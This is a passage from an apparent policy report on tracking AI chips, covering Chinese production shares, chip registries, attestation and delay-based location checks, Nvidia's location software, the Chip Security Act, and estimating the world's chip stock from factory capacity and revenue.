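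BIS could learn much more from the same system by extending the quarterly reports to cover approved designers. The foundries already know the quantities, and the additional reports would give BIS a production total covering almost every AI chip made outside China, though not those made inside it.

### Finding Chinese chips, and their share of the world's computing power

Nearly all of Huawei's Ascend chips are probably in China, although US records don't show where they are. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't satisfy demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He said small quantities could go to countries with urgent needs.

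Outsiders can find some of the buildings that hold Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one site in Inner Mongolia holds Ascends with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of the total for all Ascends made in 2024 and 2025. Huawei claims to have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of linked 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), but the announcement gives no addresses. If each super-node has 384 chips, like the system Huawei introduced in 2025, together they contain more than 384,000 chips.

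No published figure gives the share of the world's computing power in Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's ownership data come close, but they combine Ascend chips with the Nvidia and AMD chips sold lawfully to Chinese companies. We can calculate a rough share from the production estimates.

Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. Adding the 575,000 from 2025, and a quarter more for other Chinese designers, brings China's total production to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The world's total was then about 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch's forecast for Huawei implies that all Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million in 2026. World production that year is less certain. It would be 24 million if the world's stock grew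 2.6-fold over the year, the rate Epoch measured up to mid-2026, or 38 million if the 23 million that Epoch forecasts for Nvidia are 60 percent of the total.

| Chips | Made by Chinese designers (H100-equivalents) | World total (H100-equivalents) | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the end of 2025 | 1.0 million | 15 million | 7 percent |
| Made in 2026 | 1.1 million | 24 to 38 million | 3 to 5 percent |
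| All chips at the end of 2026 | 2.1 million | 39 to 53 million | 4 to 5 percent |

If Huawei made only the 300,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought Chinese memory could support in 2026, the final share falls to about 2.5 percent. At the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei, it rises to about 7 percent. It is unlikely to be higher, because Epoch estimates that China has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of that. This leaves less than 7 percent for Chinese-made chips and lawful imports together.

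Chinese-made chips probably account for between 2.5 and 7 percent of the world's AI computing power, with 4 or 5 percent the best guess. Their share by number of chips is larger, since Epoch expects Huawei to make one Ascend for every four Nvidia chips in 2026.

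## Counting by customer and counting by chip

US records don't include Huawei's chips, and they mostly list Nvidia's as totals for each customer. A typical entry gives the number of units a named company bought or was due to receive, and the new monthly reports have no field for serial numbers. A record that followed each chip would give its serial number, the building it was last in, and who checked that it was there.

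### How matching totals can hide missing chips

Suppose two data center operators, North and South, each buy five servers. Inspectors count North's servers on a Monday and South's on the following Thursday. North's swap and South's repair happened before the inspections, and South's resale happened between them.

| Event | Count at North | Count at South | What serial numbers would show |
|---|---|---|---|
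| The seller delivers ten servers | 5 | 5 | 1 to 5 at North, 6 to 10 at South |
| North sends server 1 to China and puts an old, weak server, 91, in its place | 5 | 5 | 1 is missing, and 91 is not on the seller's list |
| Server 6 burns out, and the builder replaces it with server 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 is missing, and 11 is new |
| South resells server 10 and borrows server 5 from North | 5 | 5 | 10 is missing, and 5 appears at both sites |

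Every row totals ten, as in the sales records, but on Thursday the two buildings contain nine servers, including the old one.

Serial numbers reveal the swap and the double count if someone compares the lists from both sites. They also show that servers 6 and 10 are gone, but a scrapped server looks the same as a resold one unless someone recorded the scrapping. They don't help anyone find server 1 in China.

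A server's serial number also identifies only the case. An operator could remove the eight accelerators and leave the labeled case in the rack, so a useful list has to include each chip's serial number.

### The identifiers and who has the lists

The simplest identifier is the serial number printed on a server or chip module. An inspector can read it with the power off, but anyone can copy a label, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Management software can read identifiers from a running machine, which is quicker than opening racks, but the operator controls the machine and could alter the output.

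A cryptographic key is much harder to copy than a serial number. The chip contains a secret key, and the manufacturer certifies a matching public key. An inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the computer checks the signature with the public key. Engineers call this attestation. The number changes each time, so an old reply can't be reused. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and then requesting a signed reply from a powered-on chip, which a dummy server could not give.

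Someone with physical access to a chip may still be able to extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) therefore proposes recognizing individual chips by measurable differences in their hardware. The method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests. Telling apart a million chips of the same model would be much harder, because even a tiny error rate would produce many false matches.

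| Identifier | How an inspector reads it | How someone could fake it | Who has the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | By eye | Copy the label | Chipmaker, server builder and, usually, owner |
| Identifier read by software | On a running machine | Alter the software's answer | Operator, and the chipmaker if the machine reports to it |
| Cryptographic key | Signed reply from a running chip | Extract the key | Chipmaker |

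Different parties hold these lists. The server builder should know which chips it put in which server, and the operator should know which rack each server is in. BIS has no general register that joins the lists, although it can ask a seller for serial numbers when it investigates a sale.

### A registry, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry of chIps' serial numbers and owners. Ideally, it would include reexports, but that would require cooperation from foreign companies and governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had already proposed an international agreement on chips with a registry as its first phase. A registry would have to track each chip for its whole lifetime to be useful for a census.

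When a chip passes its final test, its designer would record its serial number, model, total processing performance (TPP) and public key. Starting with finished chips avoids guessing how many dies failed in packaging. The server builder would then add the number of the server that contains the chip.

When a chip was transferred, the seller would report the sale and the buyer would confirm that the chip had arrived at a particular address. A chip reported as sent but not as received would be a lead for investigators. Because a transfer would update the chip's existing entry, a chip that moved from Singapore to Malaysia would be counted once, whereas the monthly reports count it twice. Moves within a city would also have to count as transfers, which would require a new rule or license condition.

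Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. If nobody recorded the replacements for two years, about 900 listed chips would be missing for legitimate reasons, and a smuggler could pass off a few hundred diverted chips as more unrecorded replacements.

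Destruction is probably the easiest step to abuse, because an owner could report a working chip as scrapped and sell it. A dead chip can't sign a message, so someone would have to physically examine it before closing its registry entry. The registry should also keep the chip's old key, so that if the chip later gave a signed reply, investigators would know the report was false.

Chips that already exist are harder to register. BIS could load chipmakers' old sales lists into the registry and ask owners to claim the chips they have. It would not learn where the unclaimed chips were, but it would learn their number and models, which it can't reliably get from customer totals.

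### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A registry still depends on people reporting honestly. Delay-based location verification tests a reported location by measuring how quickly the chip replies to a landmark server, a computer at a known place. BIS had suggested this method to applicants for national VEU status, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls it the most promising approach. Satellite positioning is less suitable because the signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

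The landmark sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 3 milliseconds. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 3-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 300 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 450 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip could therefore be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in Hainan or anywhere farther away.

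If the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign the message and the calculation doesn't subtract that time, the maximum distance it gives between the chip and the landmark grows by 200 km. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several landmarks. Each measurement puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

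A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that an operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A chip in Johor on a congested network could take as long to reply as a chip in Hainan, so inspectors would have to follow up a slow reply in some other way.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fiber lines can make a chip look closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. Because internet routes are indirect, a verifier might assume that signals cover only 100 km of ground per millisecond and place a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 500 km. On a nearly straight private line, the same reply could come from 1,000 km away. Assuming the highest possible speed prevents this but makes the circle of possible locations larger. That assumption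 doesn't help if a smuggler has taken control of the landmark, or has extracted the chip's key and put it in a small device in Johor.

### How accurate the method is

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests of a method that located a B200 to within 79 km where there were many landmarks nearby. The method located an older V100, whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away, to within 298 km. The chips were rented and offered no signed proof of identity, so it identified them by fingerprint.

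Other figures are less direct. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports mandatory tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) for timed replies and says this is enough to identify the country almost perfectly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a third-hand estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

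The claim that a timed reply can identify a chip's country is reasonable for Japan or Germany but weaker around Singapore. Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia are both within about 30 km of Singapore, so even at its best, the method could confuse the three countries. Many of the data centers with probable Chinese tenants are in Johor and Batam, where a timed reply can show that a chip is not in China, but confirming which building it is in still takes an inspection.

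Researchers have also demonstrated a basic version on H100s. According to Transformer, they used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so a national system might not need a purpose-built network.

### Chips that can't reply

A chip can reply only when someone has installed it, switched it on and connected it to a network. That excludes chips in warehouses, in transit or in data centers cut off from the internet for security. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, when chips cannot reply. A smuggled chip would later fail to report from its approved site, but so would a chip that had not yet been installed. If a registry included an expected installation date, investigators would at least know when to start checking for a reply.

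Chips already in use may need a software update, and owners who have moved theirs illegally are unlikely to install it. Avellar and Grunewald say governments and companies could introduce the method in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years.

Features that need new hardware would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with the meters would take four more years to become sufficiently widespread. The estimate assumes that factories keep making new chips.

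### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring data centers. A small program on each server reports temperature, power use, errors and inventory to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its code so that customers can inspect it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system also uses communication delays to check whether chips are at authorized sites.

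The software works on H100s and other Hopper chips, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An H100 can therefore appear in the inventory without signed proof of its identity.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. A neocloud is a company, such as Megaspeed, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Customers will be able to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start, which models it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse. It is also unclear whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit.

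Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total shipped to date. The requirement should raise the number, but it does not cover data centers in the United States or foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of location check mandatory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

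The committee's text allows regular on-site audits or inventories as well as software and hardware, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would have a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill, and could waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. That criticism is fair, since North and South could both pass an audit they knew about in advance.

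The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the text had changed very little.

Even if Congress passes the Act, it won't create a worldwide list of chip locations. It covers only chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad, which leaves out the roughly 72 percent of AI computing power that is in the United States. The standard in the committee's text is "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". A company could meet it by showing that its chips were outside China, without naming the building they were in.

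### The dispute over tracking

Chip companies have argued that tracking is technically doubtful, expensive and bad for security and customer trust. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia's staff never put this in writing and that the company did not comment. Two weeks later Nvidia announced a requirement for its own customers, which made the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain, at least for its newer chips.

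The projected costs are small for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald report IAPS's estimates as less than $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The higher annual figure would pay for 500 servers at $25,000 each and is about the price of 370 accelerators. But these estimates come from supporters of the method and don't include the cost of investigating every chip that fails to reply.

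The security objection is that outsiders could use a tracking function to interfere with the chip. Nvidia insists that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Signing a random number requires neither and doesn't reveal the data on the chip. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because flaws in any new networked software can give attackers a way in. Operators that can't accept the risk could ask for on-site audits instead, if the Commerce Department allowed them to choose. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would choose the method, whereas Rehman thinks the Department would.

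Customer trust may be the hardest problem to solve by engineering. Lee, Amin and Lun report in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says* that Beijing summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. Distrust could push foreign buyers toward Huawei's chips. Few can switch while Huawei is short of chips at home, but more could as its production grows, so a visible and limited check is likely to do less damage than a secret one.

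### Asking an owner to send back a chip

Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler check that needs no new software. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime, and data centers already have routines for swapping out broken chips. They suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

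The check works on chips that are old, switched off or still in their boxes. It requires a list of serial numbers, secure storage, and staff who can recognize a replica or a chip with someone else's label. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative buyer might get one chip back before the deadline. Doing so repeatedly would be much harder, especially if the chips had gone to many buyers. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier, whose records should show where the parcel started.

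BIS could instead ask an operator to show the chip on live video. An inspector would tell the staff which rack to open and perhaps have them hold up a code, so that it would be harder to pass off a prerecorded or computer-generated video as live.

| Method | Works if the chip is off | What a successful check establishes | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes, for printed numbers | The building | Copied labels or dummy servers |
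| Signed and timed reply | No | An area tens to hundreds of kilometers across | Extracted key or compromised landmark |
| Random return request | Yes | Probably the country | Replica, or a chip flown back in time |
| Directed live video | Yes, for printed numbers | The building, if the video is genuine | Faked video or copied labels |

Return requests are especially efficient when all the missing chips come from a few sites. If five of 100 equally large data centers had lost all their chips, requesting 59 chips at random from a complete list of serial numbers would be as likely to reveal that chips were missing as visiting 45 of the sites, assuming the owners could not get the missing chips back in time.

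## Comparing the records with estimates of total chip output

Requesting 59 random chips is a fair test only if the list of serial numbers is complete, and judging that requires an outside estimate of how many chips exist. Analysts estimate the total from factory capacity or chip companies' revenue. Comparing that estimate with US records gives a rough idea of how many chips the records miss.

### From wafers and memory to finished chips

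Factory capacity is a good guide to output when customers want more chips than they can get. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing power in 2026, so most production lines are probably running.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* follows three inputs. TSMC makes the dies on its most advanced silicon wafers, memory companies supply HBM, and TSMC joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS. A chip needs all three, so the scarcest input limits output:

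finished chips = (smallest of: good dies ÷ dies per chip; packaging places; memory ÷ memory per chip) × share that work

In a hypothetical quarter, every chip has two dies and 192 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's B200. TSMC makes 3.6 million good dies, enough for 1.8 million chips. It also has 100,000 packaging wafers that hold 15 chips each, enough for 1.5 million chips. The memory companies deliver 250 million gigabytes, enough for only 1.3 million chips. If 5 percent of the packages fail, output is about 1.24 million chips, and the leftover dies are stored for the next quarter.

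Memory was perhaps the scarcest input in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But an analyst who knows only the memory supply can't tell how many chips it became. The same 250 million gigabytes could have gone into any of these:

| Chip | Memory per chip (gigabytes) | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.1 million | 3.1 million |
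| H200 | 141 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| B200 | 192 | 1.3 million | 3.0 million |
| B300 | About 290 | 0.9 million | 2.0 million |

The number of chips varies by a factor of more than three and the computing power by a factor of 1.7. Analysts also often start from memory companies' sales in dollars, and the price of memory is uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) estimates it at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At those prices, $3.75 billion would buy 188 million to 375 million gigabytes.

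The packaging method has produced a large underestimate in at least one case. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. The higher figure assumed that wafers meant for the next model, Trainium3, would go to Trainium2 instead. Josh You and colleagues now estimate that Amazon got about 2 million, so the forecast was 30 to 45 percent too low. Amazon may have obtained more packaging later in the year, but an inspector relying on the forecast would have missed at least 600,000 chips.

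Epoch's component figures don't provide an independent total, because Epoch derives them from its estimates of chips sold. It works out how many wafers and how much memory those chips would have needed, then compares the result with analysts' estimates of supply. A large mismatch would reveal a mistake, but a match doesn't prove that the count is right, because chips from smaller designers that Epoch doesn't track use some of the same supply.

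### From revenue to chips

Public companies have to report their revenue, and misreporting it is a crime, so revenue is a firmer starting point than capacity. For Nvidia, the calculation is:

chips of one generation = revenue from computing products × hardware's share × generation's share ÷ average price

Between February 2024 and January 2025, Nvidia's data center division earned $102.3 billion from computing products, not counting networking. Josh You and colleagues attribute 95 to 99 percent of such revenue to hardware and about 80 percent to the Hopper generation, and they put the average price of a Hopper chip in 2024 at about $28,200. With 97 percent for hardware, that gives:

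$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.8 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

Their price range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip gives 2.5 million to 3.2 million chips. The price is hard to estimate partly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers, and its revenue figure doesn't separate the two.

Nvidia has published totals for its sales outside China through October 2025, which can be used to test this method. In the H100-equivalents below, each Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 H100s.

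| | Nvidia's figure | Epoch's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8 percent |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15 percent |
| Both generations, in chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2 percent |
| Both generations, in H100-equivalents | 10.9 million | 10.1 million | −7 percent |

The total number of chips is nearly right only because the two errors mostly cancel. The Hopper estimate also agrees with Nvidia's figure partly because the modelers adjusted their assumptions to bring it closer. After correcting a programming mistake, they found that their estimate exceeded the number of Hopper chips Nvidia had announced, so they raised their price assumptions slightly.

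Nvidia reported 6 million Blackwell chips on a slide, but it counted each of the two dies in a package as a chip. Using that figure as a count of packages would overstate the total by 3 million.

The other designers publish less, and analysts have to start from whatever is available:

| Designer | Starting point | Step to a chip count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips, about $13 billion in 2025 | Take Google's share, then divide by an estimated price | The mix of cheap and expensive TPUs |
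| AMD | More than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024 | Divide by reported prices | AMD combines AI chips with other processors in most of its accounts |
| Amazon | About 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two sites | Assume that these are about half the total | The assumption of a half |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' counts | Choose among them | The analysts disagree |

For Google, even the price is an estimate. Josh You and colleagues add up the cost of a TPU's parts and then allow for Broadcom's profit margin:

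price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPU that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50 percent margin, $2,500 at 60 percent and about $2,860 at 65 percent. The mix of models affects the estimated number of chips more than the margin does. For $12 billion, Google could have bought 2.9 million of the small v6e model at $4,100 each or 1 million of the large v7 at $12,000 each.

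In January 2026 the modelers changed their assumptions about the mix and the margins after hearing from experts. This raised their estimate of the number of TPUs by about 5 percent and their estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36 percent, without any increase in actual production.

### The world's stock and yearly output

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The latest published figure, from Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is around 20 million in May 2026.

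By coincidence, the five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes about half of those chips and over 66 percent of the computing power to Nvidia. That is roughly one H100-equivalent per Nvidia chip and half of one per chip from the other designers. A census of Nvidia's chips alone could cover two-thirds of the computing power and still miss about 10 million chips.

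Growth rates make it possible to fill in the other years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that the computing power added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, the figures would be:

| Period | Added (H100-equivalents) | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|
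| Through 2023 | | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 3.7 million | 5 million |
| 2025 | 10 million | 15 million |
| January to September 2026, projected | 16.5 million | 31.5 million |
| October to December 2026, projected | 8.5 million | 40 million |

The projection reaches about 19 million at the end of March 2026, close to the figure published in May. It may be somewhat high for later in the year, because it implies that the stock grew 2.8-fold in the year to June, whereas Epoch measured 2.6-fold, and because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. But 40 million is near the bottom of the range of 39 to 53 million implied by Epoch's forecasts for Nvidia and Huawei.

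These totals count chips that designers have delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. They exclude finished chips in Nvidia's inventory, chips from smaller designers, and sales by Nvidia before 2022, Google before 2023 and the others before 2024. This makes the totals too low, but sales have grown so fast that the early ones would add little.

### A balance like the one for nuclear material

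Nuclear inspectors use a simple calculation to check whether a plant's uranium or plutonium is all there. They take the stock at the last inspection, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what they can measure on site. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". For the world's AI chips, the equivalent is:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production − retirements − chips located

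The first three terms give the stock that should exist on 30 September 2026. The opening stock on 1 January was 15 million H100-equivalents, and projected production adds 16.5 million. Retirements are harder to estimate. Fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have failed at the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one supercomputing center.

Owners also retire working chips that have become too expensive to run, but chips sold before 2024 make up only about 4 percent of the stock. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a chip for frontier training about four years after its release, but other customers can keep using it for less demanding work. The balance should therefore subtract a chip only when someone has destroyed it. Subtracting 0.1 million chips for retirements leaves an expected stock of 31.4 million.

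The number of AI chips that have been located depends on whether evidence from outside government counts. BIS has not published a count of the chips whose locations its officers have confirmed. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used satellite images and permits to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power.

| | Using published US confirmations | Using Epoch's tracked sites |
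|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January 2026 | 15.0 million | 15.0 million |
| Production, January to September (projected) | +16.5 million | +16.5 million |
| Retirements (assumed) | −0.1 million | −0.1 million |
| Located | 0 | −13.8 million |
| Unaccounted for | 31.4 million | 17.6 million |

Epoch estimates how many chips each building can hold, but nobody has counted the chips inside, so calling 13.8 million chips "located" is generous. Most of the 17.6 million chips "unaccounted for" are presumably in ordinary data centers whose owners know where they are, rather than stolen or hidden.

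### What a 10 percent error hides

Suppose that the estimates of the opening stock and of production could each be wrong by 10 percent, or about 1.5 million and 1.65 million. If the errors were independent, the usual way to combine them would be:

√(1.5² + 1.65²) ≈ 2.2 million

But both estimates use similar assumptions about prices, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in the other. If both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the errors add up to 3.15 million.

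Error in the estimate of total output hardly matters while 17.6 million chips are unaccounted for, because no plausible error could explain a gap that large. It becomes a serious problem as a census nears completion. If inspectors had found 95 percent of the expected stock, 1.6 million chips would still be unaccounted for, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether those chips were hidden or had never existed.

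Is 10 percent a reasonable figure? Most of Epoch AI's estimates for a single model and quarter have a 90 percent interval reaching about 1.5 times above and below the middle value. If one treats that as plus or minus 40 percent, the error in a total of *n* independent estimates of equal size is

40 percent ÷ √*n*

It takes 16 such estimates to bring the error down to 10 percent. Epoch has many more, but they are far from independent, and a few of Nvidia's products dominate the total. Published totals also differ by more than 10 percent. Stanford HAI's 17.1 million, for example, is 14 percent above 15 million. So an error of 10 percent looks somewhat optimistic.

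A 10 percent error in the estimated world total of 20 million H100-equivalents for May 2026 would be 2 million. That is almost seven times the computing power of the largest data center that Epoch AI lists for June 2025, which had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. Larger sites have been built since. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Horinger site, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents, at 7 percent of the size of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2, and the error would be about 1.7 times that. ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic was also using roughly 1.2 million in total at the end of 2025. A company with 2 million hidden H100-equivalents could train a frontier model, and the discrepancy would still be within the error of the world total.

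Some conclusions don't depend on such precision, including which country and companies an inspector would start with. Suppose the true stock is 10 percent larger than the estimate and every missing chip is abroad. The US share falls from 72 percent to 65 percent, still a clear majority. If the five largest American cloud companies own none of the missing chips, their share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 falls from 71 percent to about 65 percent.

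Estimates for China also agree fairly well at this level of detail. ChinaTalk estimated China's supply by adding up its sources of chips and, separately, by working back from what its AI models would need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of the supply to such rentals. If that share applies to the 2.8 million, about 1.8 million were physically in China. That is 9 percent of a stock of 20 million, close to the 10 percent that Epoch derived from customs and production data. The match may be partly luck, since ChinaTalk said it would be "shocked" if its number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

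However, smuggling can't be measured by subtracting all known lawful chips from estimated world production. Epoch's highest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is smaller than the error in the estimate of world production. Most of the remainder could come from a wrong guess about the price of an H200. To find smuggled chips, investigators have to follow particular shipments, as they did in the Super Micro case.

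The calculation works much better at a single site, where inspectors can check a list of serial numbers instead of estimating prices. Nuclear inspectors likewise draw up a separate balance for each area of a plant, where they can measure what goes in and out. Extending the foundries' quarterly reports to approved designers such as Nvidia would similarly improve the calculation for the world total.

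### Why a billing address is a poor guide to location

Nvidia's revenue by country does not show how the world's chips are divided among countries, because for years the company reported it by the customer's billing location. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 attributed about 18 percent of revenue, or $23.7 billion, to customers billed in Singapore. The report explained that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing and that shipments there were less than 2 percent of revenue.

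If all of this money had been spent on Hopper chips at $28,200 each, the invoices would imply 840,000 chips in Singapore, while the shipments would imply fewer than 93,000. An analyst who used the invoices would overcount Singapore's chips by about 750,000 and undercount, by the same total, the chips in the countries that received them.

The invoices are accurate records of sales, but they don't show where the chips are. The large gap between billing and shipping locations isn't by itself evidence of smuggling, because in many legitimate sales the buyer and the chips are in different countries. Smugglers can take advantage of how common these sales are.

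The shipping figure also has limits, because chips that reach Singapore may soon go on to Johor, and chips first shipped elsewhere may end up in Singapore. Singapore's true share of installed AI chips could therefore be above or below 2 percent, but it is very unlikely to be 18 percent. That share would amount to 840,000 H100s, which would need about a gigawatt of power before cooling, a large amount for a city-state.

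Sorting by customer has a similar problem. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Amazon and the others. This is a sensible way to work out who owns the chips, but these companies have data centers on several continents, so a table of owners isn't enough to locate the chips.

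### How much of the stock US export records locate

Epoch's customs-based shares are a better starting point, because they are based on where goods are shipped. By this estimate, 72 percent of AI computing power is in the United States, 10 percent is in China and 18 percent is elsewhere. Dividing the shares outside the United States further takes some guesswork.

The five countries that came under the license requirement in November 2026 have perhaps 3 percent of the stock projected for the middle of that month. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad in clusters large enough for frontier training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that about three-quarters of China's remote capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Together these estimates imply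 that Chinese companies rent about 0.9 million H100-equivalents in Southeast Asia, or 2.5 percent of the projected stock. American and local customers in the five countries also have chips, so the share could be as high as 6 percent.

License applications would be a misleading source for this row. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action. Counting the requested chips would more than double the estimated number of chips in the five countries.

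No published figure gives the share for other countries where sales need a license, such as those in the Gulf, so the table assumes 2 percent. That leaves 13 percent for allied countries and others with no general license requirement. China's 10 percent consists of about 4.5 percentage points for Chinese-designed chips and 5.5 for foreign chips, including smuggled ones.

The next step is to assume what share of each group has an address in a BIS license file or an EEI filing. These shares are guesses based on how the rules work. They are low for allied countries, whose servers mostly come straight from Taiwan, and high for the Gulf, where most sales should have a license file.

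| Group | Share of world stock: best guess (range) | Best US export record for a typical chip | Part with an address record (assumed range) | Resulting share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent (65–75) | None | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Allied and other countries with no general license requirement | 13 percent, remainder (8–15) | None, or an EEI filing if shipped from the United States | 0–20 percent | 0–3 percent |
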